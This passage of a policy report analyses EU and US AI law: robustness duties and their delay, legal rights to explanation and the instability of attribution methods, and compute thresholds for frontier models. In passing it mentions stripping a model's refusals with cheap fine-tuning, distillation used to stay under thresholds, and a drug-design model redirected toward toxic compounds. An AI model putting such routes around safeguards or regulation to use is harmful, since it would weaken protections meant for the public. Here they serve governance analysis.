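The planned standards also keep the Act's split. In StandICT's *Artificial intelligence*, the summary of the draft cybersecurity standard repeats paragraph 5's list of attacks almost word for word, including adversarial examples. The X-ray company would therefore consult one document on how to treat its 88% figure and another for its 30% figure.

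A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", in Tamponi and colleagues' paraphrase. Unlike the Act, this definition doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks, so it is closer to how researchers use the word. Another ISO/IEC standard lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness, along with unseen data and environmental conditions. But no real classifier performs equally well under all circumstances, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change the system must withstand or how much its performance may drop. A company that quoted it in a compliance file would be replacing the Act's "appropriate" with something even harder to measure. The definition could also cause confusion, because a report on "robustness" in the ISO sense might consist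 entirely of attack tests, which would count as evidence of cybersecurity under the Act.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the European standards will settle such questions even when they arrive. The JRC wants a few general requirements that cover all sectors but are clear enough to guide particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues think is hardly feasible. They would prefer general standards supplemented by more detailed ones for each domain, plus a repository of tests that the standards bodies keep up to date. That seems to suit robustness better, given how little the two medical studies had in common, although having more documents to write could also cause more delays.

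Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to robustness to help companies until the standards are ready. Some of its advice is usefully concrete. For a system that detects false reports, it describes a test in which the provider replaces 5% of the words in each report at random and studies how sensitive the system's answers are to the change. But the provider chooses the metrics and the thresholds for how much change is too much. In the guide's example of a system for employee promotions, the provider's own design team sets the thresholds.

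The legislators were therefore right to leave the wording of Article 15 open rather than set a percentage, but the EU has so far implemented it without a standard that supplies the necessary tests. Until there is one, the provider decides what "appropriate" means, unless a regulator or court disagrees.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation's recitals give the late standards as one reason for the delay. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the X-ray classifier would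 get the 2028 date, assuming it needs an outside assessment under the device rules.

It is disputed whether the extra time will help. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give Brussels more time. That seems fair for robustness, since a later date does not define "appropriate" or "consistently". But applying Article 15 in August 2026 would have exposed companies to a duty before anyone had worked out what it required, so the delay is defensible if the standards bodies use it to work that out.

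The amending law may also narrow the duty for some products. The Commission can now limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where a product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The amending law also draws more attention to an existing shortcut for cybersecurity under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part. Robustness has no equivalent shortcut. The X-ray company couldn't use the cybersecurity shortcut because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of other products could use it for their attack results, but they would still have to address accidental change.

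Another rule in the amended Act could discourage companies from making their systems more robust. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. Suppose the X-ray company starts selling its classifier in July 2028. It can keep selling the unchanged classifier, which loses seven points on the new scanner, without meeting Article 15. If it retrains the classifier to recover those points, a regulator might treat the retraining as a significant change, and the company would have to comply in full.

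## What did interpretability become in rights to an explanation?

Interpretability researchers study how a model works inside, while laws on automated decisions usually require an "explanation" or a "statement of reasons". The EU's AI Act, EU data protection law and US lending rules mostly require reasons that a person can use, and none of them requires an account of the model's inner workings. EU data protection law and the US rules also require the reasons given to be the actual reasons for the decision. Companies often derive these reasons from attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a decision. Those scores depend on company choices that the recipient never sees.

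### Three meanings of "explanation"

Suppose a lender's model declines a loan application. An engineer might explain the decision by describing the mechanism, the calculations that turned the application into a score. A data scientist might give an attribution, which lists how far each input pushed the score up or down. The applicant probably wants reasons she can act on, such as "your credit report shows a card balance near its limit", so that she can pay off the balance or prove the report wrong.

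A traditional scorecard can serve all three purposes on one sheet of paper, because the score is a sum of points and anyone can see which answers lost the most points. Many lenders now use models made of hundreds of decision trees. The lender has the complete model, but nobody can usefully read it, so the lender runs a second program after the decision to produce an attribution. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation, and they call it faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for that applicant.

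### How Shapley values divide a score

The best-known attributions use Shapley values, which game theorists invented to divide a joint payoff among players. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a lending example. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant it would approve. Her late payments add 3 to the score and her recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (the share of her credit limit she is using) add 4, but only when they occur together. In total, she scores 9.5 above the reference.

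The method starts from the reference applicant and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. For factor j out of m factors:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[s\big(B_\pi(j)\cup\{j\}\big)-s\big(B_\pi(j)\big)\right]$$

Here π runs over all the orders, B is the set of factors switched before j, and s is the resulting score. Four factors can be ordered in 24 ways. Utilisation adds 4 in the twelve orders where it comes after credit history and nothing in the other twelve, so its Shapley value is 2.

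| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The main attraction of the Shapley values is that they add up to exactly 9.5. But a letter that gives the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender declines anyone who scores more than 6 above the reference, correcting either of those factors alone would leave her at 6.5 or 7, still declined. Correcting utilisation alone would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan. The letter would give her no reason to check the utilisation figure, even if it is a mistake in her credit report.

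Shanklin and colleagues use the example to examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in denial letters. They don't offer a simple replacement. Listing the one factor whose correction would help most also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed.

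### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act is about information for organisations that run high-risk systems, such as banks. An earlier draft required these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". "Users" meant those organisations, which the final Act calls deployers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) analysed that draft and concluded that it required transparency, not an explanation as computer scientists understand the term. A provider might include an attribution tool to help a bank's staff interpret scores, but a clear manual could also help.

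According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article gives an affected person the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

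This wording suggests that the reasons should be usable, but it is as open to interpretation as the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15. A bank could reply that a model scored the application, that an employee reviewed the score, and that debt and late payments were the main elements. It is unclear whether "main" means the elements with the largest Shapley values or the facts most worth disputing. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes the second view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

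Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee makes the final decision.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, and lawyers argued for years about whether it created a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no such general right and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what it did require. The court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

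A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

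The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. Its main purpose is to help them express their point of view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

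The judgment therefore requires reasons that are both usable and true. If the Vienna court finds that the actual profiling differed from what Dun & Bradstreet told CK, the company must explain the difference. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Denial notices in US lending

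American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires an adverse-action notice to state the specific principal reasons for the denial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

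The same interpretation requires little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It need not give more than about four reasons. It may choose them by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or by any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. But it may not leave out a principal reason, even one that looks irrelevant to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.

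The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders not to use complex algorithms that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In an endnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew this circular and another on its sample forms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but for now the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

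The duty itself survives. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal left the statute and the official interpretation unchanged. A newer rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it hurt a protected group more than others. Shanklin and colleagues report that it kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Accurate notices arguably matter more after that change, because a false reason can hide the kind of discrimination that remains unlawful.

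| Provision | Who receives the explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Information for interpreting outputs; an attribution may help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Usable reasons and the AI system's role |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person | Usable reasons that reflect the procedure actually applied |
| US Regulation B | The credit applicant | Principal reasons that accurately describe the factors scored |

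### How much attributions vary

Bordt and colleagues made the best-known case against using attributions for these purposes. They distinguished cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank can choose among many plausible explanations and has no incentive to choose the most revealing one.

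Their experiments, on small public datasets, showed how wide the choice is. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person, based on twelve inputs. One version of SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, gave the first input a strong contribution, while a counterfactual method called DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate classifier were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

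Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained a tree-based model on each, and examined 400 declined applicants from each set. They used Shapley values to measure how much each model input contributed to the gap between an applicant's score and those of 50 people who had narrowly passed. They first drew those 50 from everyone who had narrowly passed, then only from those whose records most resembled the applicant's. The leading reason for the decline changed for 32% of applicants, although the model and the applicants' records stayed the same.

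One applicant, chosen as an example because the change was so large, had a serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with the general group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 (favourable factors offset the excess) and card debt contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, so the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61 and that of card debt rose to 1.14. Everyone in both groups had narrowly passed, so a lender could argue that either comparison follows the CFPB's interpretation. But if two methods give different main reasons for a third of applicants, it is less clear that their results are "substantially similar".

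The simulation also gives some support to attributions. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. This stability with a fixed comparison group suggests that a lender should state the group as a condition of the claim.

Even the way a company groups its data can affect an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who fears a lawsuit because an explanation shows that age strongly influenced a decision. The vendor keeps the same classifier but regroups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", hoping for a different explanation. The paper found that simple changes like this do influence SHAP's results.

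*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness across sets of models that predict about equally well, using a rank correlation on which random attributions score about 0 and the maximum is 1. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME, another popular attribution method, scored 0.71. On wine quality, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. Neither dataset concerns credit, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a method validated on one problem will be faithful on another. LIME's explanations can also differ from one run to the next because it relies on random changes to the input, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026).

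"Faithful" has several technical definitions. Sufficiency tests whether the factors named in an explanation are enough on their own to keep the model's prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether removing those factors changes it. In the loan example, an explanation that names only high utilisation does well on comprehensiveness, because removing that factor takes 4 off the score. It does badly on sufficiency, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short credit history. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third, infidelity, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They recommend choosing a test according to what the explanation is for. A lender that tells a regulator only that "our explanations are faithful" has not said which test it used.

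Turning the numbers into sentences can also introduce errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested language models that write up SHAP values as prose. In 86% of the cases where the text got a factor's direction wrong, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. In the German credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, although it sounds bad. In one test on employee records, the text got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. A person who received an explanation with this kind of error might try to change something that had helped them.

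These results show that a lender can fill in the form correctly, listing factors that its model really scored, and still leave the applicant with a poor idea of what decided the case. None of the researchers examined notices that lenders had actually sent, so their work doesn't establish how many real notices are wrong.

### Do people need the mechanism?

A defender of current practice can reply that applicants don't need to know how the model works. Someone whose credit report lists another person's debt needs to know that this debt affected the decision, so she can get the report corrected. Printing a thousand decision trees wouldn't help her. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions as explanations. Counterfactual explanations suit this purpose well, because "you would have got the loan with an income €10,000 higher" gives a person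 a target and a figure to dispute.

This is a good answer as long as the stated reason determined the decision. It wasn't enough for CK. If she had argued against the "equal weighting" of her data, she might have been disputing a calculation that had nothing to do with her refusal. The woman in the loan example would have a milder version of the same problem. Both reasons in her letter are true, but it leaves out the error that led to the refusal.

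A counterfactual can also be true but misleading. Suppose a model marks people down for living in a certain postcode, and one applicant would have passed with either a different postcode or a higher income. If the lender tells her only about the income, she gets accurate information she can act on, but she doesn't learn about the postcode penalty, which she would most want to contest. With over 100 counterfactuals available for each person, a lender will usually have a harmless one to offer.

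Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. That is sound advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help an individual applicant, who has only her own decision letter and no access to the model. She still needs reasons, and somebody with access needs to be able to check them. The Court's ruling on trade secrets makes such checks more practical in Europe, because a company that wants to keep its formula from a customer must still show it to the authority or court.

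A counterfactual is easier to check than a ranking of reasons. A lender might state, "Version 4.1 would have approved this application if utilisation had been 30% instead of 85%, with everything else unchanged." An examiner can confirm or refute this by running the model once, because the statement specifies the model version, the change and the conditions. It doesn't prove that utilisation was the most important reason, so the examiner should also test factors the lender didn't mention.

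### Claims about large models

Most of the evidence on attributions comes from models that score tables of data. Large language models are harder to explain because they take in free text and spread each calculation over billions of parameters. Researchers can find patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, then suppress or strengthen a pattern and see whether the output changes.

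Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess written applications. An experiment that suppresses patterns inside the model could support a narrow compliance claim, such as "in this version, suppressing the patterns we associate with age changed 3 of 500 test decisions". It could not support "the model does not use age", because the model may also represent age in patterns the researchers haven't found. It also couldn't fully explain why the model declined one applicant, because current methods recover only part of what a large model computes. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, so the lender can't simply paste it into the denial letter. The lender would get better evidence by changing one fact in the application, running the model repeatedly on both versions of the application, and reporting how often the decision changed.

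## What is lost when training compute stands for dangerous capability?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws for the most capable AI models, and they identify those models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, but two models with the same number can differ greatly in what they can do. Defenders of the measure say it was meant only as a first filter, to decide who must run tests. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to using it that way. The three states allow fewer corrections and add a revenue test that has little to do with danger.

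### A number known in advance

If a law required safeguards for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody would know whether it covered a new model until somebody had tested that model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a low score can reflect a weak tester, so a developer who tested badly would escape the requirement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows what legislators wanted from a definition. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A compute threshold gives developers advance notice because they have to arrange the chips before they can train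 anything. The law also covers a company that has only begun training but "intends to use" enough compute.

Legislators also had a reason to expect large training runs to produce capable models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis of an earlier draft that AI progress had come mostly from using more resources, so the frontier models "at any given point in time" were generally the ones that took the most compute to train. This claim compares models only with others from the same period, a qualification that is lost when a statute sets a fixed compute threshold.

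### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate for a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

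For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}$$

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's, so EU law would presume it highly capable, but California law would not count it as a frontier model.

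The estimate depends on which parameters are counted. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the parameter count N should then include only those in use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. Mistakenly using the total gives 6.0 × 10^25, well above it.

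SB 53 adds up the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on feedback about the model's own attempts) or other material changes. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would be a frontier model. An outsider who knew only the parameter count and the number of tokens in the original run would still calculate 3.6 × 10^25.

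Outside checking is therefore the weak point, and experts have disagreed about whether any model has passed the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after the law passed, put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concluded that no model met it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also counts a handful of models above it. There is confusion even about the unit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of these laws, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, while the statutes count total operations.

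### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, but the developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, as CSIS notes, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

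Compute is therefore evidence here, and it can be contradicted in either direction. It is supposed to show how a model compares with the leading models. A model that can give expert help with a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may rank far behind the leaders. Its developer would then have a better argument for leaving the regime, although the model would be as dangerous as before. The Center for Data Innovation praises this relative definition because it keeps the category small. A small category helps if the law exists to watch new and poorly understood models, but much less if it exists to control a particular danger.

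Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that used 10^24 operations to teach that model virology, or to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, would be far below that. The rule spares thousands of small businesses EU paperwork when they adapt a model to their customers. But it also treats changes that use little compute as minor, although developers can remove a model's refusals with very little training.

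### California's threshold and its copies

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had crossed it then, and sees no strong technical basis for it. The order set the figure as a placeholder, to apply until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions. It also set a second threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws adopted 10^26 as a permanent definition and left out the biological threshold.

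SB 53 applies its compute threshold to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general output and a wide range of tasks. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly committee had proposed $100 million, to avoid burdening start-ups. Brookings estimated that about five to eight companies fell under the law.

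Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report serious incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and not have to publish any safety tests. A competitor with $600 million in revenue would have to publish summaries of its tests, even if its model were weaker and trained with only 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

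Revenue shows which developers can afford compliance staff, and SB 53 explicitly uses it to identify "well-resourced" ones. According to the law's findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) made a more principled case for regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, partly because triggers based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date. But revenue alone doesn't identify those businesses, so SB 53 still relies on compute to find them.

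New York began with a more elaborate definition. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, the use of a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and adopted California's $500 million revenue test.

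Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The law uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that, from 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay for a yearly independent audit.

| Law | Training compute | Money | Smaller models |
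|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, rebuttable | No test | The Commission can designate them |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Outside |
| New York, as first signed | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million in compute for the model | Inside if distilled from a frontier model for over $5 million |
| New York, as amended | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Outside |
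| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Outside |

The state laws are less clear than the EU guidelines about modified models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model in California, because the state's definition includes the original run. The start-up is probably not a "frontier developer", because that definition depends on how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. The developer definition in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead refers to training with computing power that meets the model definition. Since the model definition includes the original run, a lawyer could argue that the start-up is covered in Illinois.

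Developers benefit from having one definition in three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. To achieve this uniformity, however, New York gave up the only rule in the three states that dealt with distillation.

### What the count leaves out

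Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that this compute halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate holds, two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10^25. At the ends of the interval, the developer would need about 3.6 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25. All three figures are below the state threshold, and the lowest is also below the EU's. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it is a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill.

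Distillation is a faster way to the same result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1 model. The small model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/65,000 of the state threshold. Mathematics isn't dangerous, but a developer could pass on other skills in the same way. Even New York's original rule would not have covered a case like this, because the compute would cost only thousands of dollars and the rule's threshold was $5 million.

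Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when somebody runs it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it needs about 8 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as many. This extra compute can improve a model's performance considerably while its training compute stays the same. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it ran with 172 times as much compute.

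Tools change what a system can do without further training. A model with access to a terminal, a vulnerability scanner and a list of targets can carry out attacks on computers that the same model could only describe in a chat window. All four laws count the operations that went into training the model, so the tools don't affect its classification. Sun and colleagues' distinction between models and systems helps to detect this change of object, in which a number that describes only the model stands for the danger of the whole system.

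Narrow models can be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. The Assembly committee's analysis, which legislators had while considering SB 53, describes how researchers in 2022 changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. These were only computer designs, and a person would still have had to make the chemicals. The bill's definition would exclude such a system on two separate grounds, its small training run and its narrow purpose.

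The compute threshold also does little to distinguish among the models above it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, projects roughly 30 notable models trained with over 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which calls the result a "compliance tax" on harmless models. That somewhat overstates the burden, because one company may own many of the 200 and the heavier duties fall only on companies with large revenues. The more serious problem is that the threshold can't show which of the 200 deserve attention. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that this led the White House to explore government review of the most capable models before release. The government was responding to a demonstrated ability, whereas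 training compute alone would have put Mythos in the same class as Grok 3.

### The defence: a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defended compute as the best available first filter for identifying models that deserved a closer look, but argued that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year, criticized the policies governments were then adopting. It argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold was likely to miss the risks it was meant to catch.

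The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that compute doesn't measure danger, but they disagree about whether legislators will remember that once they have a convenient number. We can check this against the laws passed since then. A law that uses compute only as a first filter should require a closer look at the models above the threshold and let somebody correct the filter's mistakes. If nobody can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold, the threshold should also be low.

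The EU's rules use training compute reasonably well. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must undergo evaluation, but its developer can present evidence that it should not be covered, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute. The exception is the modification rule, which uses compute to decide whether a change is important enough to regulate, even though the change may be important for reasons unrelated to the compute it required.

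In California, the compute filter works as Heim and Koessler intended only for the richest companies. Compute and revenue determine which developers must assess catastrophic risk, and the capability thresholds that each developer sets and describes in its published framework then guide its safeguards. A frontier developer with less revenue meets the compute threshold but doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold, however dangerous it proves to be, and no official can designate it as covered. California also uses the threshold to decide which incidents developers must report. The argument that compute can be known in advance doesn't support this use, since nobody needs to predict harm that has already occurred.

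New York's amended definition and Illinois's definition have the same gaps. The audits in Illinois don't close them, because an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law and doesn't look for dangerous models that fall outside it.

The scope of California's SB 53 is also harder to correct than its drafters first planned. According to the bill's author, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended that the scope be adjustable. The July 2025 draft let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not to include less wealthy developers or those well behind the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the Legislature, the first of them due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on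 carrying out the law, still lists which companies to cover among the open design questions.

### Higher stakes in Congress

A misplaced compute threshold does limited damage under state laws, because they mostly require developers to write, publish and report. The result is some needless paperwork for the developer of a harmless model above the threshold, or no report to the public on a dangerous model below it. Some proposals in Congress would make much more depend on whether a model meets the definition.

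The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, copies California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, so its definition of "advanced" would decide who needs permission to sell a product. Training compute would be a poor basis for that definition, since a developer could stay under a compute threshold by distilling a model that had already been approved.

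The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict the "inputs" to developing frontier models, which include compute. Counting operations is the right measurement for a limit on compute, because the law would be restricting compute itself rather than using it as a proxy for dangerous capability.

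The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the same federal body write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would bring back the problem that led legislators to use compute, because a developer would again have to build and test a model to learn whether the law applied. A simpler fix is to keep the compute threshold and restore what the states dropped. A developer knows before training whether it will use biological sequence data or another model's outputs, so a separate biological threshold and a distillation rule with a low cost floor would preserve most of the advance notice. Only a power to designate smaller models, like the Commission's, would remove some of that certainty, and it would matter most for models that every advance test had missed.

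## What happens when a company's own risk threshold becomes a legal duty?

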